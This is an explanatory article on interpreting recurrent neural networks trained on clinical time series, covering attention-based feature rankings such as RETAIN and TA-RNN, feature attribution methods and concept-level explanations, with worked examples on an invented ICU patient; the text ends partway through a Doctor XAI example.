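# Explaining recurrent neural networks on clinical time series: attention-based feature rankings and concept-level explanations

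## Hospital records, recurrent networks and what an explanation has to do

Hospitals keep an electronic health record for each patient, with vital signs, laboratory results, drugs, procedures and notes, nearly all time-stamped. Over the past decade researchers have trained neural networks on these records to predict events such as kidney injury, heart failure or death hours or days ahead. Many of these models are recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which read a sequence step by step and keep a memory of earlier steps. A well-known example is the kidney model of Tomašev and colleagues, built on the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. According to the review *Does Artificial Intelligence Make Clinical Decision Better?*, the model predicted 55.8% of inpatient episodes of acute kidney injury and 90.2% of those that later required dialysis.

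An RNN outputs a probability without a reason. A doctor who sees a 34% risk of kidney injury cannot tell from the number whether to stop a drug, look for an infection or ignore the alert. According to *Real-Time Clinical Decision Support Based on Recurrent Neural Networks*, which describes a kidney-injury model tested in two Korean hospitals, little is known about how to turn such outputs into decisions because the models are black boxes. Two kinds of explanation aim to supply the missing reason. One ranks individual features by how much they contributed to the prediction, often using the network's attention weights. The other tests whether the network uses a clinical concept, meaning a patient state or pattern that clinicians recognise, such as infection.

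### The record as a grid

The table shows part of the first 48 hours in intensive care for an invented patient, a 68-year-old woman admitted after bowel surgery. Creatinine is a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. Ketorolac is a painkiller from a class (NSAIDs) that can harm the kidneys.

| Feature | Hour 2 | Hour 12 | Hour 20 | Hour 26 | Hour 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine (mg/dL) | 0.9 | | | 1.0 | 1.3 |
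| Heart rate (per minute) | 84 | 88 | 104 | 110 | 102 |
| Temperature (°C) | | 37.0 | 38.4 | | 37.8 |
| White cells (thousand/µL) | 8.0 | | | 15.2 | |
| Ketorolac given | | yes | | | |
| Antibiotic given | | | | yes | |

Doctors diagnose acute kidney injury by the 2012 criteria of KDIGO, an international guideline body. *Improving pediatric post-acute kidney injury care* lists them: a creatinine rise of at least 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours, a rise of at least 50% from baseline within seven days, or urine output below 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour for more than six hours. *Predictive model for acute kidney injury in critical patients with pulmonary embolism* gives the creatinine thresholds for the higher two of the three stages: 2.0 to 2.9 times baseline for stage 2, and three times or more for stage 3. Her creatinine rise of 0.4 mg/dL between hours 2 and 48 puts her in stage 1. A useful model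 would raise its estimate of her risk around hour 26, when she does not yet meet any criterion.

The network receives the record as a matrix with one row per hour and one column per feature (the table above swaps the rows and columns). Most of the matrix is empty. If nurses chart her heart rate every hour and her temperature every four, and the other entries are as shown, 67 of the 288 cells in her 48-hour matrix hold a value. *Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series with Missing Values* (Che, Purushotham and colleagues, 2018) used two real intensive-care datasets in which more than 80% of values were missing. Real matrices also have far more columns. *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records* (Mincu, Baur and colleagues, 2020) used 70,770 features per hour, of which 38,600 were yes-or-no variables.

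The simplest ways to fill the empty cells are with the feature's average value or the patient's last measurement. Che and colleagues also tried giving the network two extra numbers per feature: a mask, which is 1 if someone measured the feature at that hour and 0 otherwise, and the time since the last measurement. At hour 40 the patient's creatinine would have a mask of 0 and a gap of 14 hours. They added these numbers because missing values are informative. Staff order tests when they are worried, and in MIMIC-III, an intensive-care dataset, the share of missing values in a feature correlated with whether patients died. In their model, GRU-D, an old measurement fades toward the average at a rate learned from the data. GRU-D reached an AUROC of 0.853 for predicting death in hospital, against 0.825 for the same kind of network with averages filled in. (AUROC is the chance that a model gives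 a higher risk to a random patient who has the event than to a random one who does not; 0.5 is guessing.) Informative missing values matter for explanation because a network that ranks "lactate" highly may be responding to the lactate value or to the fact that somebody ordered the test.

### The MIMIC datasets

Much of the research on explaining such networks uses MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), a family of de-identified datasets from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes 38,597 adults with 49,785 hospital admissions between 2001 and 2012. The median stay in intensive care was 2.1 days, and the average admission had 4,579 charted observations and 380 laboratory measurements. Version 3.1 of its successor, *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues,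 2024), covers 364,627 people and 94,458 intensive-care stays from 2008 to 2022. Researchers need only take a short course and sign a data use agreement to get access, which largely explains the datasets' popularity.

The two datasets overlap in time and come from one hospital, so a method that works on both has still been tested in only one place. Che and colleagues note that MIMIC-III has no standard rule for which patients and variables to include. Two studies of mortality on MIMIC-III may therefore include quite different patients, which makes their scores hard to compare directly.

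### How a recurrent network reads the record

At each hour *t* the network takes the new values, $x_t$, together with its own activations from the hour before, $h_{t-1}$, and computes new activations $h_t$. Activations are the list of numbers a layer of the network holds at one time step; in an RNN they also go by the name of hidden state. Plain RNNs handle long sequences badly, because the signal that trains them shrinks or explodes as it travels back through many steps. The review *Evaluation of trajectory analysis for disease risk assessment* describes the two usual remedies. Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) add a memory cell with three gates that discard, store and pass on information. Gated recurrent units (GRUs) do a similar job with two gates. With $c_t$ as the candidate for the new state, the GRU that Che and colleagues use comes to this:

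$$r_t = \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1} + b_r)$$

$$z_t = \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1} + b_z)$$

$$c_t = \tanh(U(r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + W x_t + b)$$

$$h_t = z_t \odot c_t + (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1}$$

The letters *W*, *U* and *b* stand for weights learned during training, σ squeezes a number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The reset gate $r_t$ sets how much of the old state enters the candidate $c_t$. The update gate $z_t$ sets how much of the old state the candidate replaces. Where an entry of $z_t$ is close to 0, the matching entry of the old state passes to the next hour almost unchanged, so a dose of ketorolac at hour 12 can still affect a prediction at hour 40. A final layer turns $h_t$ into a probability.

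In a logistic regression, a doctor can read the weight on creatinine as its effect on risk, which is the same for every patient. No weight in a GRU has that meaning. The weights stay the same from hour to hour and from patient to patient, but the effect of a creatinine value depends on the gates, which depend on everything earlier in the record. A reading of 1.0 mg/dL may raise the risk of a patient who started at 0.6 and lower the risk of one who is recovering from 2.0. Each activation also mixes many features, so there is no reason to expect one that stands for creatinine alone. The simplest GRU that Che and colleagues trained on MIMIC-III had 99 input features and 100 activations, so by the equations above it had 60,000 weights before the final layer.

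### Where recurrent networks stand in 2026

The main alternative to the recurrent network is the transformer, which relates all the steps of a sequence to each other directly instead of passing a memory from step to step. On hourly grids, the choice between the two has made little difference. In *Cross-Representation Benchmarking in Time-Series Electronic Health Records for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) predicted death in intensive care on MIMIC-IV and got an AUROC of 0.794 from an LSTM and 0.806 from a transformer. A plain network with no special treatment of time also got 0.806. Models that read the record as a stream of time-stamped events instead of a grid did better, with 0.857 for one pretrained on 2.57 million records and 0.830 for decision trees given counts of events. In this comparison, the representation of the record seems to matter more than the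 choice of model.

For kidney injury, the difference between architectures depends on how far ahead they predict. In *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) trained an LSTM with attention, a convolutional network and a transformer at a Korean hospital and tested them on MIMIC-IV. At onset the three were nearly equal, with AUROCs between 0.956 and 0.963. At 48 hours ahead, the LSTM dropped to 0.851 and the transformer to 0.900. The transformer was also the steadiest when Lee and colleagues simulated continuous monitoring, with a new prediction every 12 hours. The MIMIC-IV sample had only 273 cases of kidney injury, and one of the study's affiliations is a company, AITRICS.

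RNNs hold up better on short sequences and small datasets. In *Renaissance of RNNs in Streaming Clinical Time Series* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a small GRU beat a small transformer (0.917 against 0.895) at predicting a racing heart in the next ten seconds from one minute of heart rate. The transformer was better at forecasting the next heart-rate value. With records of just two eye-clinic visits, *Automated Triage for New Keratoconus Referrals Using Multimodal Deep Learning* reports 0.93 for an LSTM and 0.84 for a transformer. On raw bedside waveforms, *Actionwave* (Peng, Hobley and colleagues, 2026) found the transformer ahead on average in intensive care and surgery, while an LSTM that reads in both directions led on two of four emergency-department tasks. RNNs are no longer the obvious first choice for a new clinical model, but they remain competitive and many existing models still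 use them.

### What counts as an explanation

A *post-hoc* explanation comes from analyzing a trained model without changing it. A *built-in* explanation comes from the model's own structure, like the weights of a logistic regression. Either kind can cover one patient, such as why her predicted risk is 34% at hour 26, or the whole model, such as which features drive its predictions across all patients. The one-patient and whole-model explanations can differ because a rarely used drug may account for almost all of one patient's score but matter little on average over thousands.

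Explanations can be judged by two standards that sometimes conflict. *Faithfulness* is how well an explanation reflects what the model used, and *plausibility* is how well it agrees with medical knowledge. Suppose an explanation of the patient's risk names ketorolac, a drug known to endanger the kidneys. If the network's output rose only because staff had repeated the creatinine test, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful. A faithful explanation would name the repeated test, which might seem odd to a nephrologist but would be more useful for understanding the model. Asking doctors whether an explanation looks right therefore measures only plausibility. Measuring faithfulness requires testing the model, for example with a removal test, in which researchers delete or replace the highest-ranked inputs and measure how much the prediction changes.

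### Scoring single features

Feature attribution methods give each input a score for its part in a prediction. Four of them appear repeatedly in clinical work.

*Occlusion* replaces one input with a neutral value, runs the model again and uses the change in the prediction as that input's score. The method is easy to understand, but the altered record may not resemble any real patient's, and removing one of two features that carry the same information has little effect on the prediction.

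*Gradients* measure the slope of the prediction with respect to each input, or how much the output would change if that input changed slightly. They take little computation but can mislead where the output has levelled off. If the predicted risk is already near its ceiling, the slope for creatinine may be almost zero even though creatinine raised the risk to that level.

*Integrated gradients* deal with this by starting from a baseline record, such as one with average values throughout, and moving in small steps to the patient's real record. A feature's score is the average slope of the prediction with respect to that feature along the way, multiplied by the difference between the feature's real and baseline values. The scores add up to the difference between the predictions for the two records.

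*SHAP* uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. It adds features to the prediction in every possible order and scores each feature by its average contribution, so the scores add up to the difference between this patient's prediction and the model's average prediction. Any real record has too many possible orders to compute them all, so in practice SHAP relies on approximations.

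A grid complicates all four, since every cell can have its own score. Forty-eight hours of the features that Mincu and colleagues used make about 3.4 million cells, and somebody has to decide how to add up the scores over time before a doctor can read the result.

Attention-based explanations are partly built-in and partly post-hoc. Some networks compute attention weights as one step of their prediction, and these weights set how much each hour or feature counts in the network's summary of the record. RETAIN, a 2016 model for health records, uses this design in order to be interpretable. Reading the weights as a list of the most important clinical features is a separate step that a person takes afterwards, and it needs the same evidence of faithfulness as any post-hoc method.

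### The dispute over single features

Mincu and colleagues object to feature rankings because a clinical state, such as infection, often spans several inputs. By hour 26 the invented patient has a fever, a fast heart rate, a high white cell count and a new antibiotic, which a doctor would read together as signs of infection. Suppose the network's predicted risk is 34%, replacing any one of the four with a normal value lowers it by two points, and replacing all four lowers it to 18%. Occlusion would then rank each of them near the bottom, although together they account for almost half of the predicted risk. SHAP would give them more credit, dividing the 16 points into roughly four each, but creatinine would still rank first with six, and infection would not appear in the list.

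SHAP and integrated gradients allow a reader to add the four scores, which works if the list is short and the reader already knows which features belong together. A fast heart rate can also come from pain or bleeding, and the score does not separate the causes. Grouping features in advance has limits too. Panigutti and colleagues grouped diagnoses with a medical ontology, but Mincu and colleagues note that hospitals typically record diagnoses at the end of an admission, too late to follow a patient hour by hour.

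Their alternative is to look in the network's activations for a direction, called a concept activation vector, that separates patients who show the concept from patients who do not. Someone must choose and define each concept beforehand, so this method will miss any cause that nobody thought to define, whereas a ranking at least covers every input. Mincu and colleagues ran occlusion and gradients alongside their concept tests and declined to recommend one approach over the other.

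## How attention weights become a ranking of clinical features

A plain RNN predicts from the activations of its final step, so any important earlier information has to stay in memory until then. With attention, the network uses the activations of every step and computes a weight for each. Attention comes from machine translation, where a single fixed-length summary works badly for long sentences. It also appealed in medicine because doctors could read the weights as a list of the hours that mattered.

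### Ordinary attention over an RNN's activations

In the usual design the network first computes its activations $h_1, \dots, h_T$. A small extra layer turns each $h_t$ into a score $e_t$, and the softmax function converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The weighted sum of the activations is the context vector $c$, from which the final layer computes the risk:

$$e_t = w^\top h_t + b_e \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{\exp(e_t)}{\sum_{s=1}^{T} \exp(e_s)}$$

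$$c = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t h_t \qquad \hat{y} = \sigma(W c + b)$$

The numbers in $w$ are trained with the rest of the network to make accurate predictions, not to provide a good explanation.

*Learning temporal embeddings from electronic health records of chronic kidney disease patients* (2026) adds this kind of attention to an LSTM and describes the weights as the relative importance of each time step. The survey *Time-Aware and Power-Law Retention Gating Mechanisms in LSTMs* makes the stronger claim that the weights in another model, ATTAIN, show exactly which past events drove a prediction. ATTAIN computes these weights by multiplying an attention weight for each past memory state by a factor that shrinks with elapsed time.

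That claim is too strong, because each activation mixes the current input with all earlier ones. Take an RNN with a single activation that keeps 90% of its old value and adds the new input, so $h_t = 0.9\,h_{t-1} + x_t$. If the inputs are 1, 0 and 0, the activations are 1, 0.9 and 0.81. Suppose the attention weights are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The context vector is then 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.648 = 0.838, and all of it comes from the input at step 1. Yet step 1 has only 10% of the attention, while step 3, where the input was 0, has 80%.

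In the invented surgical patient's record, the only new entry at hour 39 is a heart rate. If the network gives hour 39 the highest weight, the cause could be that heart rate, the ketorolac dose at hour 12, the white cell count at hour 26 or some combination of them. A list of "the most important features at hour 39" would still contain only the heart rate.

*Dipole* (Ma, You and colleagues, 2017) mixes the inputs even more. It predicts the diagnoses of a patient's next visit from insurance claims, using one RNN that reads the visits forward and another that reads them backward, so the activations for each visit contain information from both earlier and later visits. Ma and colleagues tried three ways of computing the attention weights: one uses each visit's activations alone, and two compare each earlier visit with the current one. In all three, the current visit's activations also go into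 the prediction directly, without an attention weight, so an early visit with a weight near zero can still affect the prediction through them.

### RETAIN's five steps

*RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) changed the design so that a reader could trace the prediction back to individual codes. Its RNNs only compute the weights, and the quantities they multiply come straight from the input. The input for visit $j$ is a list $x_j$ with a 1 for every diagnosis, drug or procedure code recorded at that visit and a 0 for every other code.

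In the first step, embedding, a matrix $W_{emb}$ turns the codes of visit $j$ into a shorter list of numbers, $v_j = W_{emb}\,x_j$. Each code has its own column in the matrix, and $v_j$ is the sum of the columns for the codes present.

**Step 2, visit weights.** One RNN reads the embeddings from the latest visit back to the earliest. From its activations $g_j$ the network computes a score for each visit and, through softmax, a weight:

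$$e_j = w_\alpha^\top g_j + b_\alpha \qquad (\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_i) = \text{softmax}(e_1, \dots, e_i)$$

**Step 3, variable weights.** Another RNN, also running backward, produces activations $h_j$. From these comes a list of weights for each visit, with one entry for each entry of the embedding:

$$\beta_j = \tanh(W_\beta h_j + b_\beta)$$

Since tanh ranges from −1 to 1, an entry of $\beta_j$ can be negative.

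**Step 4, context vector.** The network multiplies each embedding by both kinds of weight and adds up the visits:

$$c_i = \sum_{j=1}^{i} \alpha_j \, \beta_j \odot v_j$$

**Step 5, prediction.** For a yes-or-no outcome such as heart failure, the risk is $\hat{y}_i = \sigma(W c_i + b)$.

Choi and colleagues compare the backward reading to a doctor who starts from the present and works back through the chart. They also chose it because an RNN that reads forward gives the first visit the same score whether the network is predicting at visit 2 or visit 50. For recent visits to count more, the scores would have to keep rising along the record, which makes the computation unstable for long histories.

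### From weights to contributions

The score before the final σ is $W c_i + b$. Writing $v_j$ as a sum of columns, with $W_{emb}[:,k]$ for the column of code $k$, gives

$$W c_i + b = \sum_{j=1}^{i} \sum_{k} \alpha_j \, W\big(\beta_j \odot W_{emb}[:,k]\big)\, x_{j,k} + b$$

Every term in the double sum belongs to one code at one visit. Choi and colleagues define that term as the code's contribution:

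$$\omega(y_i, x_{j,k}) = \alpha_j \, W\big(\beta_j \odot W_{emb}[:,k]\big)\, x_{j,k}$$

In this example, a patient has two visits. Doctors record a skin disorder at both visits and a cardiac dysrhythmia (an irregular heartbeat) only at visit 2. The embeddings are (2, 0) for dysrhythmia and (0, 1) for skin disorder. The network has computed visit weights of 0.25 and 0.75 and variable weights $\beta_1$ = (0.5, 0.2) and $\beta_2$ = (0.8, −0.4). The output weights *W* are (1, 1) and the bias *b* is −1.

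| Visit | Code | α | β ⊙ embedding | Contribution ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Skin disorder | 0.25 | (0, 0.2) | 0.05 |
| 2 | Dysrhythmia | 0.75 | (1.6, 0) | 1.20 |
| 2 | Skin disorder | 0.75 | (0, −0.4) | −0.30 |

The contributions add up to 0.95. Adding the bias gives a score of −0.05, and applying σ gives a risk of about 0.49. Dysrhythmia ranks first by a wide margin, and the skin disorder at visit 2 lowers the risk.

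The visit weights alone show only that visit 2 has three times the weight of visit 1. Both codes in visit 2 share the weight 0.75, although one raises the risk and the other lowers it. In the data that Choi and colleagues used, a visit had three codes on average and as many as 62, so a visit weight often doesn't show which codes mattered. A visit with a high α can also have little effect on the prediction, because the contributions of its codes can cancel out.

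Ranking features also requires deciding how to combine a code's contributions across visits. Adding the skin disorder's two contributions with their signs gives −0.25, which makes it a mild protective factor. Adding their absolute values gives 0.35, which makes it a feature of some importance but with no direction. The same choice arises when averaging over many patients.

Contributions are also in log-odds of the event, like the score, so a contribution of 1.20 does not mean 1.20 percentage points of risk. The same contribution changes the risk a lot when the risk is near 0.5 and very little when it is already close to 0 or 1.

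### What the contribution formula holds fixed

For a given record, ω divides the score exactly among the input codes. Ordinary attention allows no such division because the inputs are already mixed in the activations. But the formula for ω treats α and β as constants, even though the RNNs compute both from the same codes whose contributions the formula measures.

Suppose dysrhythmia had been missing from visit 2. With the weights held fixed, the score would fall by 1.20, from −0.05 to −1.25, and the risk would fall to 0.22. But the two RNNs would receive a different input for visit 2 and produce new weights. If these were α = (0.5, 0.5), $\beta_1$ = (0.5, 0.6) and $\beta_2$ = (0.8, 0.2), the two skin-disorder codes would contribute 0.3 and 0.1, giving a score of −0.6 and a risk of 0.35. Removing dysrhythmia would then lower the score by 0.55, less than half of its 1.20 contribution.

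So ω divides up the score using the weights that the network computed. Doctors are more likely to ask what the risk would be without the dysrhythmia, which requires deleting the code and running the network again, as in occlusion. The two results agree only if deleting the code barely changes the weights. Both RNNs begin with the latest visit, so a code there can change the weights of every earlier visit, whereas a code in the oldest visit affects the other visits' weights only through the rescaling in softmax. The gap between the two results is therefore likely to be largest for recent events, which are often the ones that interest a doctor most.

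A code can also affect the score solely through the attention weights. If a record of ketorolac had almost no direct effect on the score but doubled the weight on the visit with the infection, ketorolac's contribution would be close to zero and its effect would be attributed to the infection codes.

The formula also gives any input of zero a contribution of zero, because it multiplies by $x_{j,k}$. The absence of a diagnosis code therefore never appears in the ranking. Laboratory values are usually standardised so that zero stands for the average, so an average creatinine contributes nothing, even in a patient for whom an average value is a bad sign. A missing value filled in with the average also contributes nothing. Che and colleagues found it informative when nobody ordered a test, but this can appear in the ranking only if the mask is a separate input.

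### The heart-failure results

Choi and colleagues tested RETAIN on records from Sutter Health, a Californian hospital network. The records covered 14.4 million visits by 263,683 patients over eight years. They grouped the medical codes into 615 categories. The task was to predict from the preceding 18 months of records whether a patient would receive a first diagnosis of heart failure, using 3,884 patients who developed it and 28,903 matched patients who did not.

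| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on code counts | 0.7900 |
| Plain network on code counts | 0.8256 |
| RNN with ordinary attention | 0.8624 |
| Two-layer RNN without attention | 0.8706 |
| RNN with visit weights from a backward RNN | 0.8717 |
| RETAIN | 0.8705 |

The standard errors are about 0.008 for the four recurrent models, so the differences among them are too small to mean much. RETAIN's simpler path from input to output did not measurably reduce its accuracy. The lead over logistic regression is real, but it is partly because the regression used only a count of each code, with no dates or order. RETAIN used only the order of visits. When Choi and colleagues added the time since the first visit, its AUROC rose by 0.003.

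Their abstract also claims that RETAIN is about as easy to interpret as traditional models. The evidence is one patient from the test set who later developed heart failure. The patient's early records list skin problems (a skin disorder, a benign growth and the removal of a lesion), and the later ones list cardiac dysrhythmia, heart valve disease and coronary atherosclerosis (narrowed heart arteries). The skin codes had contributions near zero, and the heart codes had large positive ones. RETAIN put the risk of heart failure at 0.2474, about twice the share of heart-failure patients in the dataset.

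Choi and colleagues then reversed the order of the visits, so that the heart problems came first and the skin problems last, and the predicted risk fell to 9.0%. When they added two kinds of drug used for dysrhythmia, antiarrhythmics and anticoagulants, the drugs had negative contributions and the predicted risk fell to 21.65%. They suggest from this that proper medication can help reduce the patient's risk of heart failure.

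The case illustrates the output well, but it is weak evidence. A cardiologist would expect heart codes to outrank skin codes, so the ranking is plausible, but that doesn't test whether it is faithful. The reversal shows that RETAIN uses the order of events, as any RNN can, but it provides little evidence that the contributions are right. The drug result shows that the network associates these prescriptions with a lower risk, which may not reflect an effect of the drugs, because treated patients may differ from untreated ones in many other ways. One patient chosen as an illustration also can't show how often the rankings look this sensible.

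### Attention in intensive care

RETAIN is still in use. *RASPER* (2026), a system that summarises clinical notes for outcome prediction, uses it to encode the coded part of the record. In this system, RETAIN outputs a list of numbers representing the patient instead of a risk, so the contribution formula no longer ends in a prediction. Other researchers still rank features by attention but calculate the ranking differently. Researchers disagree about whether such rankings are faithful. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* warns that attention weights are not importance scores, while Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, got some of their most faithful explanations by combining attention with gradients.

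Kaji, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *An attention based deep learning model of clinical events*, wanted weights that a doctor could read directly, without RETAIN's extra calculation. They took 56,841 stays from MIMIC-III, cut them into days up to a maximum of 14, and built 225 inputs per day from vital signs, laboratory results, drugs and demographics. An LSTM predicted three events for each day: sepsis, heart attack and treatment with the antibiotic vancomycin. They placed the attention before the LSTM, on the inputs themselves. For each feature $k$, with $x_k$ holding its 14 daily values, the network computes

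$$a_k = \text{softmax}(W_k x_k) \qquad y_k = a_k \odot x_k$$

and passes the reweighted values $y_k$ to the LSTM. This removes the mixing problem at the point where the network applies the weights, since $x_k$ holds only one feature's values. The model reached an AUROC of 0.876 for sepsis on the next day, 0.833 for vancomycin and 0.823 for heart attack. The heart-attack score hides a weakness. At the threshold that Kaji and colleagues chose, only 2% of the next-day heart-attack alerts were correct.

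The softmax here runs over days, separately for each feature, so every feature's weights add up to 1 across the stay. The weights show on which days a feature has the most weight, but not whether one feature matters more than another, because even a feature with no effect on the prediction has weights that add up to 1. For example, a patient's heart rate might have a weight of about 0.07 on each of 14 days, while a drug has a weight of 0.9 on day 3. The drug would rank first for day 3 even if the LSTM depended mainly on heart rate, since the LSTM's own weights can amplify a small input or suppress a large one.

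Kaji and colleagues listed the features with the highest weights on each day and gave medical reasons for them. For one patient, the top feature on the day of a heart attack was nitroglycerin, a drug for chest pain. In a septic patient, the antibiotic ceftriaxone and the stomach drug ranitidine had high weights. Kaji and colleagues suggested that very ill patients often get ranitidine to prevent stress ulcers. Across all patients, the day's highest haematocrit (the share of red cells in the blood) ranked near the top in all three models. For sepsis and vancomycin, they attributed this to intravenous fluids, which dilute the blood.

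Several of these readings are sensible, but the same method could explain almost any list. One reading attributes the weight on warfarin in the sepsis model to doctors stopping the drug in severe infections. Another attributes the weights on lisinopril and furosemide, which lower blood pressure, to their use in septic patients whose pressure is already low, although doctors would ordinarily withhold both drugs from such patients. Because the weights have no sign, a high weight is equally consistent with a drug that staff gave and one they withheld.

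They acknowledge that the weights do not show whether a feature raises or lowers the risk, and that clinicians would find the heatmaps hard to read at the bedside. Their most useful finding is that many of the top features were treatments, such as antibiotics, which reveal that a doctor already suspects infection. They conclude that such a model would only repeat clinicians' own assessments. For the surgical patient, the risk might rise at hour 26 because of the antibiotic order, by which time her doctor would have known about the infection. Here the ranking was useful for finding a fault in the model, which is an easier task than explaining single predictions to a doctor.

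### Time-aware attention and its successors

*TA-RNN* (Al Olaimat and Bozdag, 2024) simplifies RETAIN and adds the time between visits. The network converts the gap since the previous visit into a vector and adds it to the visit's features. A single RNN then produces both the visit weights α and the feature weights β. The context vector is the same weighted sum as in RETAIN, with the time-adjusted features in place of the embeddings.

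Unlike RETAIN's, the feature weights β pass through a softmax, so they are always positive and add up to 1. A small network with a hidden layer also replaces the single set of weights *W* after the context vector, so the score no longer splits into one term per feature. Al Olaimat and Bozdag rank features by β averaged over visits, or by α times β, instead of using RETAIN's contribution formula. Neither ranking includes the patient's actual values or what the final layers do with them.

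Al Olaimat and Bozdag's main task was predicting which patients with mild cognitive impairment would progress to Alzheimer's disease, using data on 1,169 patients from a long-running research study. In a model that used six visits, the fifth and sixth had the highest weights. The top features were a dementia rating scale, a short test of mental state, a word-learning test and a questionnaire on daily activities. They found the same pattern in one patient whose progression the model had predicted correctly. They conclude that these features have the most influence on the model's predictions and note that this agrees with earlier studies. The tests measure the decline that defines the disease, so a good model would be expected to use them, and the match with the literature shows that the ranking is plausible.

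The accuracy results give little independent support to the weights. On the Alzheimer's data, a version without attention scored 0.852 with two past visits and 0.905 with six, on a measure that penalises missed cases more than false alarms. The full model scored 0.851 and 0.901. For predicting death on MIMIC-III, TA-RNN had an AUROC of 0.733, compared with 0.731 for RETAIN, but 70% of the patients in that dataset had only two visits, so the visit weights had little to rank.

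Jafari, Zamanifar and Farhadi (2026), in *TA-RNN-Medical-Hybrid*, extended the model with medical knowledge and reported an AUROC of 0.82 on MIMIC-III, against 0.73 for their run of TA-RNN. They represent each diagnosis by a list of numbers derived from SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary, using the wording of its terms and the links between them. Training leaves these embeddings unchanged. To rank a patient's diseases they multiply the visit weight by the length of the disease's embedding $\mathbf{e}_d$, add up the visits, and divide by the highest total:

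$$C_d(t) = \alpha_t \, \lVert \mathbf{e}_d \rVert_2 \qquad S_d = \sum_t C_d(t) \qquad \hat{S}_d = \frac{S_d}{\max_k S_k}$$

A disease with $\hat{S}_d$ above 0.70 gets the label "severe", any other disease above 0.40 is "moderate", and the rest are "mild". Jafari and colleagues describe the explanations as "ensuring faithfulness to the underlying predictive process".

The formula does not support that. It omits the feature weights β, which the network uses. It also omits everything else the network learned about the disease, because the length of the embedding was fixed before training and contains no information about who died. If the embedding for heart failure is 10% longer than the embedding for pneumonia, heart failure will score 10% higher in every visit that lists both, for every patient. The top disease always scores exactly 1, so every patient has at least one "severe" disease, even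 patients whose predicted risk is low. Jafari and colleagues do note that the labels reflect importance to the model, not clinical stage.

In the two-visit example, dysrhythmia would total 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 and the skin disorder 0.25 + 0.75 = 1.0. Dividing by 1.5 would give the skin disorder a score of 0.67, making it a moderate driver of risk. RETAIN's formula, applied to the same weights, gives it −0.25, a small reduction in risk. Adding up visits also favours diseases that recur. Jafari and colleagues report that chronic diseases with high scores contribute disproportionately to the risk of death, but they define a chronic disease as one that appears at several visits, so part of that finding results from the summing itself.

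Li and Padman (2025), in *Chain-of-Influence*, stayed closer to RETAIN. They followed 1,422 patients with chronic kidney disease through eight visits, three months apart, and predicted which would progress to end-stage disease, as 6% did. Two LSTMs compute visit and feature weights, and transformer layers between them let the visits interact. Their contribution score is RETAIN's ω without the output weights *W*:

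$$C[t,i] = \alpha_t \sum_k \beta_{t,k} \, W_{emb}[k,i] \, x_{t,i}$$

The omission makes no difference in the two-visit example because *W* is (1, 1). If *W* were (1, −1), the true contributions of the skin disorder would change sign, but *C* would stay the same. The real model has no single *W*, because the transformer layers and a small network come between the weighted features and the risk, so *C* is an approximation of unknown quality.

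Diabetes ranked first both in this model and in a RETAIN model trained on the same patients. But eGFR, the standard estimate of how well the kidneys filter, ranked sixth in this model and fourteenth in RETAIN. Although the two models predict about equally well (AUROC 0.960 and 0.930), a nephrologist's idea of how much kidney function matters to the prediction would depend on which ranking they saw.

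Li and Padman also tested the ranking by masking the feature with the highest total score at every visit and measuring how far the model's log-odds moved. The average change was 0.51, compared with 0.21 for a feature from the middle of the ranking and 0.11 for one from the bottom. The pattern was the same on MIMIC-IV. This is direct evidence that the scores track what the model uses, at least well enough to tell strong features from weak ones.

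The links between features that give the model its name have much less evidence behind them. Li and Padman calculate the influence of feature *i* at one visit on feature *j* at a later visit by multiplying three numbers: the score *C* of *i* at the earlier visit, the score *C* of *j* at the later one, and the average transformer attention between the two visits. The attention term is the same for every pair of features, so nothing in the product is specific to the link between *i* and *j*. Two features with high scores at neighbouring visits will appear connected, whether or not the model ever combines them. From such links, Li and Padman infer a chain in which stage 5 kidney disease at one visit drives later hospital use and then the final risk. They caution that the chains are statistical associations and not causes, but the masking test covers only the scores of single features and visits,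 so it does not show that the chains describe how the model works.

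## How a clinical concept is tested inside a trained network

Mincu and colleagues object that even a faithful ranking of single features can miss a condition that shows up across several of them, such as the surgical patient's infection. A ranking also can't include anything that isn't an input. Hospital records rarely have a column for dehydration, so it usually can't appear in the ranking, however strongly the network responds to its signs. A doctor can treat dehydration, whereas high creatinine is only a sign that the kidneys are already working poorly.

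This objection concerns the readability of rankings, not their faithfulness. One early remedy grouped related inputs in advance using an existing medical classification.

### Grouping diagnoses with an ontology

An ontology is a catalogue that also records how its entries relate to each other. *Doctor XAI* (Panigutti, Perotti and Pedreschi, 2020) uses the ontology of ICD-9, the system in which American hospitals coded diagnoses until 2015. Its codes form a tree. All codes that begin with 276, for example, are disorders of fluid, salt and acid balance, and the digits after the dot make the diagnosis more specific. The network it explains is Doctor AI, a GRU that reads the codes from a patient's past visits and predicts the diagnoses at the next one.

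Doctor XAI does not need access to the network's activations or weights. To explain one patient's prediction, it first finds the most similar patients in the dataset. The similarity of two codes depends on how far down the code tree their closest shared ancestor lies. If 276 is three steps below the top, then 276.1 and 276.2, each one step further down, have a similarity of (2 × 3) / (1 + 1 + 2 × 3) = 0.75. Two codes that share only the top of the tree have a similarity of 0.

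The method then makes artificial patients by deleting whole groups of codes from these neighbours' records. Panigutti and colleagues give the example of a patient with four visits:

- Visit 1: 276.1, 276.2
- Visit 2: 276.4, 530.1
- Visit 3: 507, 530
- Visit 4: 276.2, 530.19

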